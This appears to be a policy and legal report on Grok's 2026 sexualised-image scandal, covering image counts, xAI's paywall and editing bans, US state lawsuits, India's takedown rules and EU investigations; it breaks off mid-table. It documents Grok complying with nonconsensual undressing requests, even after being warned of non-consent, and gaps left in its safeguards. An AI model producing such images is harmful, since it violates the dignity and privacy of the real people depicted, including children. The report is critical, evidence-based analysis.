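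The estimate doesn't show how many people had their photos altered without consent. The researchers didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, so they couldn't separate edits of real people from pictures made from text alone. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, writes of "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images", which is more than the estimate supports.

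Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) also estimated, in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images and checked a selection by hand. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and children and covers two fewer days. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in those nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The jump began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

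AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure isn't comparable with the 0.5% in the table because it includes 18-year-olds, relies on an AI model's age estimates, and may include images that weren't sexual.

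*Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk has denied being aware that Grok ever made "any naked underage images". The estimate of 23,000 doesn't directly contradict his denial, because it includes children in swimwear or underwear. The survivor alleges something graver, that Grok used photos of her to generate new illegal images.

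X was also slow to remove what Grok had posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January. Deleting a post didn't always delete the picture.

### What xAI's measures could prevent

All four measures date from January 2026:

| Measure | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
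| Paywall, 9 January | Making and editing images on X | Paying users, and Grok's app and website |
| Ban on revealing edits of real people, 14 January | X, including paying users | Grok's app and website |
| Blocking by country, mid-January | Revealing images of people, where the law forbids them | Other countries |
| Musk's "R-rated" standard, 14 January | Adult content showing invented people | Real people whom Grok fails to recognise as real |

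**The paywall** could stop people who wouldn't pay, and Conger and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the number of images on X. But for the paywall's first five days, subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in photos. Grok's website also kept producing graphic sexual images for free, according to a timeline by Futurism.

**The ban on revealing edits** went much further, because it should have made Grok refuse the request from anyone. It had a clear effect on X. Conger and colleagues reported that by 22 January Grok was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in some other close-fitting clothes. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) described another test, in which the safeguards caught the more obvious requests and missed others.

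The ban had much less effect in the chatbot. Nine Reuters reporters asked Grok for sexualised edits and in some cases told it that the people pictured were abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok often complied even after being warned that the person hadn't consented or would be humiliated.

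Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round of tests and 29 of 43 in a later one, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, which summarises other outlets' reporting. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the fall could be chance. The reporters also picked requests that Grok ought to refuse, so neither figure shows how often ordinary users got such images. It is more useful to compare Grok with systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused comparable requests, so effective refusals were clearly possible.

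Businesses can't tell from Reuters' tests how xAI's API would respond. A company that builds Grok into a product and lets customers upload photos should test what the API refuses and add its own checks.

**Blocking by country** covered more kinds of image than the editing ban, because it also applied to images made without a photo. X said it would block all Grok and X users from making images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where this was illegal. It wasn't immediately clear which countries those were, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

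A country block also depends on where the user is, and the person in the picture may live somewhere else. A woman in a country with a strict law gets no protection from a block there if the person altering her photo lives in a country without one. The block may help xAI obey local law, but it is a weak way to protect people whose photos anyone in the world can see. (Regulators in India and Europe took up the scandal under their own laws.)

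**The "R-rated" standard** is a rule about what Grok should make, and enforcing it requires technical safeguards. Musk wrote that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as R-rated films do, and that this would vary with local law (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

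On paper, this would rule out every sexual image of a real person that people complained about, but Grok has to tell whether a face belongs to a real person and whether an invented person looks adult. The comparison with films also leaves out the main problem, which is that the people whose photos Grok altered hadn't agreed to it. Film actors have agreed to appear, and a film rating is about what the audience should see.

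In June 2026 Grok was still hosting highly sexualised AI images of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), which retells a *Wired* investigation. xAI removed the links *Wired* had found. The findings are good evidence that xAI's own checks had missed material it had promised to deal with, but weaker evidence about new images, because images still online in June could date from before the January limits.

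### Is a paywall a safeguard?

The argument for the paywall is that it reduces abuse and makes abusers easier to find. A subscriber usually leaves a name and payment details, which the police can follow up. Someone who wants to harass a stranger has to pay first and may lose the account. The paywall also applied on X, where Grok posted its edits in public. Experts told Conger and colleagues that this public spread and the scale of the scandal set it apart from earlier cases.

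xAI has some evidence that identifying users matters. In July it sued a Grok user in a federal court in Texas, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images. Its court filing also linked the company's reports to at least 244 arrests, according to Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*. In the same filing xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which puts the responsibility on the person who makes the request.

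But identifying a user helps only if the police get the details. According to Dupré, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, making more than 90% of its reports useless.

Critics reply that a paywall lets xAI charge for the harmful function. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that limiting Grok's image tools to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable", as Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Subscribers could still get the same altered photos, and their payment did not help the people pictured.

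*The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. A company with that much sexual traffic stands to lose subscribers if it sets stricter limits, which gives it a commercial incentive not to. However, the figure measures traffic rather than revenue and covers sexual uses in general, so it doesn't show how many people paid to make images of real people.

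The stronger argument for the paywall is that it reduced the number of images, but this argument also has limits. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok was making about 270,000 sexualised images a day before 9 January. Even if the paywall had cut that by 90%, about 27,000 a day would have remained.

xAI didn't apply the paywall as a consistent safeguard either. It left image-making free in the Grok app for about ten more weeks. The paywall on X is best seen as an emergency brake, worth using for the five days before the ban on revealing edits. If Grok refuses to sexualise real people, a paywall adds a little protection against the requests that get through. Without those refusals, xAI is charging for the abuse.

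### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed consumer protection lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the companies formerly called xAI. They accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards, so the cases depend heavily on what the companies promised.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Circuit Court for the City of Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
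| Main allegations | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and hid the risks | The companies gave misleading assurances, hid known defects, and acted unlawfully by offering Grok without adequate safeguards |
| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | A court order to stop, refunds for consumers, and the return of gains | A permanent court order and the return of gains |

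Oregon's additional claim could succeed even if all the companies' public statements were accurate. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield says that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

Virginia, arguing its own case, similarly says the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed the spicy setting to win users for a lagging product. It also says their published instructions had Grok assume good intent and placed few limits on sexual content. Reuters found that rival systems refused comparable requests, which supports the claim about industry standards.

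The size of the fines depends on what a court counts as one violation. Oregon wants each misrepresentation, omission or unfair tactic to count separately. If a court found ten, the maximum would be $250,000, which is trivial for SpaceX. Having to return their gains could cost the companies more, but the states would have to show how much of the subscription income came from the alleged violations. A court order requiring Grok to refuse certain edits might matter more than fines or repayment.

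The companies blamed users in a statement that Dupré quotes, saying that people who tried to make this material had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". They also said they "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections, and that Grok is meant to refuse every request for explicit pictures of children or any real person.

Whether the safeguards were prompt is debatable. X banned revealing edits 16 days after use of the editing feature rose sharply on 29 December, and by then Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images. The claim about refusals is also narrow, because "explicit" need not cover a photo altered to show someone in underwear. Even a safeguard designed to refuse every request may still fail.

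The January promises could be harder to defend. Virginia says X misled people about its limits on editing photos of real people, because users could still make such images through Grok's app and website. The companies could answer that the promise applied only to Grok's account on X, as Conger and colleagues described it. A court would then have to decide how an ordinary person would have understood the promise.

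Both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations, according to Rankin. Virginia's investigators also ran their own tests shortly before the state sued and got inconsistent results, Popular AI reports. That might mean Grok's safeguards had improved since February, though safeguards that work only some of the time would still let through some sexual images of real people.

New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that also names Musk personally. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the suit alleges that Grok made child sexual abuse material showing real children in the state and that the companies ignored years of warnings. If New Mexico shows that those warnings reached Musk, his denial that he knew of such images will be harder to believe.

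No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true. As of 2 December, the Virginia and Oregon cases were both unresolved.

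## How India's rules were applied to Grok on X

In January 2026 India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to act on Grok's sexual images and report back, or risk losing its legal protection for what users post. X got two extra days, and by 11 January it had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to government sources. India doesn't appear to have penalised X over Grok since. Under rules in force since 20 February, platforms must remove a sexual AI video within two hours of a complaint from the person shown in it.

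### The ministry's notice and X's replies

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) discussed Grok with X before writing to the company. Storyboard18, citing the newspaper Mint, says officials summoned senior members of X's India team on the last working day of 2025. The team demonstrated how Grok edited images, but its explanations didn't convince the officials.

On Friday 2 January the ministry sent a formal letter to X's chief compliance officer in India. *'Grave violation of dignity'* reproduces the full text, and News On AIR's *Centre issues notice to social media platform ‘X’ over obscene content* (2026), from the state broadcaster, gives a matching summary. The letter contained five orders:

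| What the ministry ordered | Deadline | What X reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Review Grok so that it doesn't produce nudity or sexualised content | Immediately | Banned revealing edits of real people on X on 14 January |
| Enforce its terms against offending users | Immediately | Deleted more than 600 accounts |
| Remove unlawful content without spoiling the evidence | Without delay | Blocked about 3,500 posts |
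| Submit a report on the action taken | 72 hours, later extended to 5 pm on 7 January | Replied on 7 January |
| Keep its compliance open to audit | Ongoing | Unknown |

X asked for the extension, according to Sinha's *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (2026). In a long reply, X wrote that it respected Indian law, that India was a big market, and that it had strict policies on nonconsensual sexual images. Government sources called the reply "certainly not adequate" because it left out how much X had removed and how it would prevent a repeat, according to ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026).

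The ministry asked for those details, and Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* describes a second notice to X. X had offered to punish users who asked Grok for such images, but officials wanted to know what would stop Grok from making them.

The removals became public on the weekend of 10 and 11 January. *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (Sam, 2026) and *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance* (The Hitavada, 2026) give the same figures and report that X admitted a mistake. Both relied on unnamed government sources, so the second article doesn't independently confirm the first.

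The 3,500 posts are about 0.1% of the 3 million sexualised images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated Grok had posted in 11 days. That total is worldwide and includes adults in swimwear, so X may have removed a larger share of the illegal material. Still, removing posts could not have been enough while Grok was making hundreds of thousands more each day. The ban on revealing edits did more, but the ministry can't take sole credit for it, because other governments were pressing X at the same time.

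The ban was also narrower than the ministry's order, which barred Grok from producing any sexualised content, including the depictions of fictional adults that Musk's "R-rated" standard allowed.

### What safe harbour protects

Under Indian law, X is an intermediary. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes an intermediary as essentially a person who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of someone else. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour from liability for third parties' information that they host or pass on.

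The protection has conditions. Either the intermediary only provides access to a system that carries other people's information, or it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. In both cases it must also carry out the "due diligence" set out in the government's 2021 Rules. The ministry's letter listed the duties that mattered for Grok:

- Make reasonable efforts to stop people posting obscene or otherwise unlawful content.
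- Remove such content after a court order or a reasoned government notice.
- Remove sexual images of a person within 24 hours of a complaint by that person or someone acting for them (the limit at the time).
- Run a complaints system and use automated tools to look for banned material.
- Appoint a chief compliance officer, who is personally responsible for compliance.

The ministry wrote that failure "shall result in the loss of the exemption", which sounds automatic. But government sources told the news agency PTI, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the question arises when someone brings a case and a court finds that the platform ignored a notice or neglected its duties. By their account, the ministry can threaten X with the loss of safe harbour but needs a court to carry out the threat.

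Without safe harbour, X would have to answer for a user's image much as if X had published it. Prosecutors would still have to prove an offence. The letter named several possible ones, including breach of bodily privacy, publishing obscene or sexually explicit material, and offences against children. A first conviction for publishing sexually explicit material carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million rupees under the Act. The fine is trivial for X, but prison is a much more serious threat to its staff in India, because the ministry also threatened X's "responsible officers".

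### Does safe harbour cover what Grok makes?

X's best argument is that Grok makes a sexual image only when a user asks for one. The user picks the photo and describes the result, so the user is the author, with Grok as a tool. X took this position in January, when it wrote that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

The ministry's own conduct partly supports X's position. When officials threatened to end X's exemption over images that Grok had generated, they implied that the exemption might otherwise apply. The February 2026 rules also place duties on "intermediaries" that offer tools for making AI content, which suggests that the ministry thinks a toolmaker can be an intermediary.

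But section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for third parties' information, and when Grok turns a user's photo of a clothed woman into a nude, the nude body comes from Grok, not the user. Altering the photo also looks like modifying information, which an intermediary relying on the second condition must not do. When someone asked for an edit in a public reply on X, Grok's own account posted the picture. Government sources told PTI that the immunity was for intermediaries like X and not for Grok.

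The case for safe harbour is much stronger when X merely hosts an image than when Grok makes one. If a user downloads a Grok video and uploads it from a personal account, X is in the same position as with any other upload. The February rules probably can't extend safe harbour to images that Grok makes. Athena Legal's *Safe Harbour And AI* (2026) explains that the government makes these rules under a power in the Act, and such rules can't normally give a company more protection than the Act does.

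xAI would gain little by arguing that Grok isn't an intermediary at all. It might escape the duties in the Rules, but it would also have no safe harbour, and prosecutors could go after it directly. No Indian court appears to have ruled on the question in a case about Grok.

### What changed in February 2026

The ministry published the new rules on 10 February, and they took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound and video depicting a person or event that people could take for real. An invented person who looks real counts. A cartoon probably doesn't, and routine good-faith editing such as colour correction is exempt.

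For lawful content, the main duty is labelling. According to the law firm JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a company offering an AI tool must add an easily noticeable label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata identifying the tool. It must not let users remove either. Google's SynthID watermark may help with the metadata, but it can't serve as the label because it is invisible.

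Platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is AI-made and check the answer. An advertiser who posts a realistic Grok or Omni clip on X in India should therefore expect to declare it.

Sinha wrote in January that labels had to cover at least 10% of the picture. That figure came from an October 2025 draft, and the ministry dropped it from the final rules.

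India's rules ban some content even if it is labelled, including nonconsensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material and anything obscene or sexually explicit. A company that offers an AI tool must use reasonable technical measures to stop people from making or sharing such content. Realistic explicit videos are banned even with consent, so much of what Grok's spicy setting was built to make is banned in India.

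The ministry also cut the time that platforms have to act. The table combines JSA's summary with the limits in Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on an Indian public information portal:

| What the platform receives | Time limit before 20 February | Time limit since |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint by or for a person shown nude, in a sexual act or in a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
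| A court order or reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour limit applies to complaints from the person affected, which is how the ministry described the same rule in its January letter. JSA mistakenly describes the limit as one for law-enforcement requests.

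The ministry published the draft rules two months before the Grok scandal, so they didn't begin as a response to it. By February the ministry had added the shorter limits and the duty to prevent banned content, and Grok is a likely reason.

### A worked example: a sexualised Grok video

Suppose a user in India gives Grok a photo of a real woman, gets back a sexualised video, and posts it on X at 9:00 on a Monday. The woman complains to X at 10:00.

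| When | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user asks | The company offering Grok | Warn users about misuse and take reasonable technical steps to stop Grok making the video |
| Before 9:00 | The user | Declare that the video is AI-made |
| Before 9:00 | X | Check the declaration and keep banned content off the platform |
| By 12:00 on Monday | X | Remove the video or block access to it |
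| Promptly after learning of the video | X | Act against the user, for example by suspending the account, and keep the evidence |
| By 10:00 the next Monday | X | Finish dealing with the complaint |

X may also have to report the user to the authorities and tell the woman who the user is. According to Vikaspedia, this applies only where the law requires it, and X must follow due process, so she may not learn the user's name quickly.

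The two-hour limit applies if the woman complains herself or asks someone to complain on her behalf. If a stranger reports the video at 10:00 on Monday, the 36-hour limit probably applies, and X has until 22:00 on Tuesday. If an authorised official sends X a reasoned notice at 14:00 on Monday, X has until 17:00 that day. If X finds the video without any complaint, it must act "expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours.

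If X missed the noon deadline, the woman or a prosecutor would have a good argument that X had failed in its due diligence and lost safe harbour for that video, though missing the deadline wouldn't make X guilty of a crime. If X knew about the video and did nothing, the rules would treat that as a failure of due diligence.

The February rules make clear that X doesn't breach the conditions of safe harbour by removing content to comply with them. Without that assurance, a removal might be treated as "selecting" information, which could cost a platform its safe harbour. The assurance protects victims, but combined with a two-hour limit it also encourages X to remove content before checking whether the complaint is true.

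The rules are less effective when Grok's own account posts the video in reply to a request. They are designed for a user who uploads something and declares what it is, and it isn't obvious who makes that declaration when Grok posts the video. The rules are even less effective if the user keeps the video in a private Grok chat. X has no chance to check it, and the woman can't complain about a video she doesn't know exists, so her only protection is whatever stops Grok from making it.

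### What India has done since

There is no public sign that India has fined X, prosecuted it or asked a court to end its safe harbour over Grok, though a case in a lower court could have gone largely unnoticed. The *India* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of government measures lists the January notice as the opening of an investigation. The ministry doesn't seem to have announced a result.

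X's partial cooperation may explain this. Another reason, Sinha said in January, is that the Trump administration opposes strict regulation of AI and content, and Musk has political connections. The ministry had once sent law enforcement officials to deliver notices to a company, but its tone with X was much milder.

On 30 March the ministry proposed an amendment to the rules to strengthen platforms' compliance with its advisories and directions, and invited comments until 14 April (MeitY, *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders*, 2026). The proposal is relevant to cases like Grok's because the January letter relied partly on an advisory the ministry had issued four days earlier. It is unclear whether the ministry adopted the proposal.

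Indian officials and politicians also kept threatening companies with the loss of safe harbour. Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026) reports that in August a parliamentary committee warned Meta it could lose its protection unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the brief removal of a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Singh's *India tells Meta* (2026) reports that two weeks later ministry sources made the same threat over child sexual abuse material on Meta's services, but described their talks with the company as practical rather than confrontational. X has less reason to fear this threat each time officials make it without going to court.

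A change to the Act itself would be more serious for X. The ministry is considering withdrawing safe harbour from platforms that use algorithms to rank, recommend or suppress content, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. X does all three, so it could become liable for ordinary users' posts as well as for Grok's. The proposal is at an early stage and needs Parliament's approval.

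## How European law was applied to Grok, and where the cases stand

The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026 and still hadn't reached a decision in early December. Regulators in Ireland and the UK, prosecutors in Paris and a court in Amsterdam have also acted over sexual images made by Grok. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic nude or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A general tool such as Grok Imagine can stay on sale if its safeguards reliably prevent such images.

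| Who acted | Law | Last confirmed step in 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened its case on 26 January, still undecided on 3 December | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Opened an inquiry in February, still open in May | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | UK GDPR | Announced an investigation in February, still open in May | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
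| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation on 12 January | £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February and later reported Musk to US authorities | Prison and fines, depending on the charge |
| Amsterdam District Court | Dutch civil law | Ordered Grok to stop in March | Reportedly €100,000 a day |

Only the Commission's row is current to December. The other authorities may have taken steps that their rows don't show, so anyone relying on one of those cases should check its status with the authority.

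### The Commission's investigation of X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large online platforms, including X, assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names two duties that X may have broken:

- X had to assess and reduce the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's health.
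- X had to send the Commission a separate risk report on Grok's features before launching them, if they had a critical impact on X's risks.

The Commission wrote that these risks "seem to have materialised". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the case would show whether X had treated Europeans' rights as "collateral damage of its service", according to EU Reporter's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

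X had banned revealing edits of real people 12 days earlier, saying it had zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity and child sexual exploitation. An official told reporters that the Commission wasn't convinced X's measures had solved the problem, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

The Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect X's premises. It can also impose interim measures if X doesn't make meaningful changes, or end the case by accepting binding commitments from X, according to a copy of its announcement on IT-Online. It doesn't appear to have done either. In January the EU ordered X to preserve documents, but the order didn't require X to change Grok. A French headline linked from Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) calls this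 order a "mesure conservatoire", which could easily be mistaken for an interim measure of the kind described above.

When the Commission opened its case, national regulators lost the power to enforce the DSA against X for the same suspected breaches. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, assists the Commission because X's European company is based in Ireland. Data protection regulators and prosecutors can carry on because they work under other laws.

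In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. In July the Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing the problems behind the fine. Neither the fine nor the July agreement settles anything about Grok. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine.

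That case took two years, and if the Grok case takes as long, a decision will come in early 2028. The Commission's case against Meta over scam adverts has been slower. It opened in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still read the file and reply before any decision. The Grok case could go faster because Grok posted its images in public and researchers have counted them, but the two earlier cases give little reason to expect a result soon.

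### Should X have assessed Grok's image tools before adding them?

X almost certainly had to assess the risks of its "edit image" button before launching it. The Digital Services Act requires a risk assessment at least once a year and before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. Sexual misuse of the button was easy to predict, especially since xAI already offered the "spicy" setting.

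For a forthcoming study, legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle examined whether X could argue that Grok is a separate product and so didn't belong in an assessment of the social network. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. On either reading, X had to assess it. The case for requiring an assessment is strongest for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, since X's users see and share what it makes there. That case is harder to make for the standalone Grok app, and the Commission's announcement mentions only Grok's features within X.

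X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found no mention of Grok as a risk in any of them. In one, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item". She also found that X treats child protection in the reports mostly as a matter of checking ages and keeping minors off the platform. That approach would miss the risk to a child who has never used X but whose photo someone else uploads.

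The annual reports are good evidence that X left Grok out of its yearly assessments. They are weaker evidence about the edit button, because X could have sent the Commission a separate report before launching the button in late December 2025. The Commission probably received no such report, or found it inadequate, since it included the missing report among X's suspected breaches.

Writing a report wouldn't have been enough either, judging by the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta. The Commission faulted Meta for not assessing how likely and how severe scam adverts were, for ignoring tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and for failing to take effective measures. By the same standard, X should have estimated how often people would try to use Grok to undress strangers, tested whether Grok refused such requests, and held back the button until it did.

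X's best argument is that it banned revealing edits fairly quickly, in January. The DSA bases fines partly on how long a breach lasted, so the ban is a reason for a smaller fine. It isn't a defence, because a duty to assess a feature before launch can't be met afterwards.

### Data protection in Ireland and the UK

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company that alters the photo is processing personal data and needs a legal basis. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, published in May 2026, argues that this led regulators to treat Grok's images as possible misuse of personal data as well as harmful content for X to moderate.

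Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for the whole EU because X's European company is Irish. Its inquiry covers four articles of the GDPR:

| Article | What X had to do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Follow the basic principles, such as fairness and lawfulness |
| 6 | Have a legal basis for processing people's photos |
| 25 | Build data protection into the design of the service |
| 35 | Assess the impact on people before starting high-risk processing |

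If X never assessed how Grok's image tools could harm people shown in photos, it may have broken both the DSA and Article 35 of the GDPR.

Since January, X has maintained that a person who asks Grok for illegal content is responsible for it. Under data protection law, X would have to argue that the user decides why and how Grok alters a photo. That argument might help X under Article 6 but would help much less under Articles 25 and 35, which concern what X did before any user typed a request.

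Privacy International says the inquiry is into xAI, but the regulator's statement names X's Irish company. A decision about how X handled photos might therefore not cover photos people upload to the separate Grok app.

Italy's data protection authority warned in January 2026 that using Grok to undress people in photos could seriously breach the GDPR and even amount to a crime. In December 2025 it had already said that deepfakes needed both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of the GDPR's extra conditions for sensitive data. The most obvious of these conditions is explicit consent, which the people whose photos Grok undressed hadn't given.

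In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office announced its own investigation in February. It is asking whether people's data was processed lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether X considered the risks and safeguards.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating X under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to have a service blocked in the UK.

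X answered with the limits it introduced on 14 January. Ofcom welcomed them but kept the investigation open.

Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover every kind of chatbot. Its case therefore concerns what people share on X and largely excludes the private chatbot, where Reuters' testers still got sexualised images that month.

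### The French criminal investigation and the Dutch order

Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms when they added Grok's sexual deepfakes to the case in January. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk for an interview in April. X denied wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a political attack.

A criminal case can lead to penalties for individuals as well as companies. In France, publishing a sexual deepfake online without consent is punishable by up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine, with higher penalties for images of children. Prosecutors have to prove more than a regulator does, because running a platform doesn't automatically make someone guilty of what its users made. Under the DSA, failing to carry out a risk assessment can be enough for a violation.

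The prosecutors also suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report of 21 March that Vergnolle cites. They have since reported him to the US authorities, according to another headline linked from Lecourrier.vn. The bikini picture that Musk shared suggests that he may have encouraged the trend, but it doesn't show whether he did so to raise X's value.

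The Dutch case moved fastest. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order. In March the court ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from making nude images of people in the Netherlands without their consent. xAI had reportedly argued that no company could prevent all abuse and that it shouldn't be punished for what malicious users did.

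The order requires a change in the product, which none of the investigations had done by then. A fine of €100,000 a day comes to €36.5 million over a year, enough to make compliance cheaper than delay. But the order protects people in only one country, and only if someone notices a breach and can prove it.

### Did Europe need a new law?

Vergnolle argues that the DSA should have prevented the scandal, because X had a duty to look for the risks before launch and reduce them, and a proper assessment would have shown that Grok's safeguards were too weak. She cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. She doubts that adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. If the Commission can't enforce the DSA over child abuse images, which are the most clearly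 illegal content, she expects it to struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make the case for a specific ban in *Targeted and Ignored*. They argue that EU law acts only after the harm, relies on victims to find and report images, and places its strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm comes from small sites that are often based outside Europe. They add that neither the DSA nor the GDPR sets a fixed deadline for removing such images, while the US and UK now require removal within 48 hours.

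For their evidence, they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. "Associated with" is broad, and manipulated images were live for only eight members, all women. For 22 members, sites showed a biography or portrait next to links to nudification tools. Many other results were leftover search entries for pages that may no longer exist. The count of eight is the most reliable, but the 22 are also alarming because a visitor to one of those pages needs only a few clicks to make a new image.

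The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Vergnolle is right that EU law can act against Grok on X before harm occurs, because the DSA's risk duty applies before a launch. But a small nudification site has no duty to assess systemic risks, and enforcing the DSA more strictly against X wouldn't change that. Vergnolle's finding that X wrote three reports without mentioning Grok is also a reason for a direct ban, because the law shouldn't depend only on companies describing their own risks.

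The first day of the ban supported her warning about enforcement. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on 2 December. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to call the ban a failure, but it offers little protection while these sites stay reachable.

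### What the new ban prohibits

The EU created the ban by amending Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists forbidden uses of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes it illegal to sell, supply or use an AI system that generates or alters either of two kinds of material:

- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent
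- child sexual abuse material

The ban does not exempt systems that were on sale before 2 December, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. It covers Grok as xAI offers it now, but not the images Grok made in January.

The ban is narrower for adults than the public debate suggests. "Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A realistic picture of a real woman in a bikini isn't covered if it shows none of these and no sexual activity. Many of the images behind the January scandal were of this kind. X's own rule against revealing edits is stricter on this point.

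| Request to an AI tool | Covered by the ban on intimate images of adults? |
|---|---|
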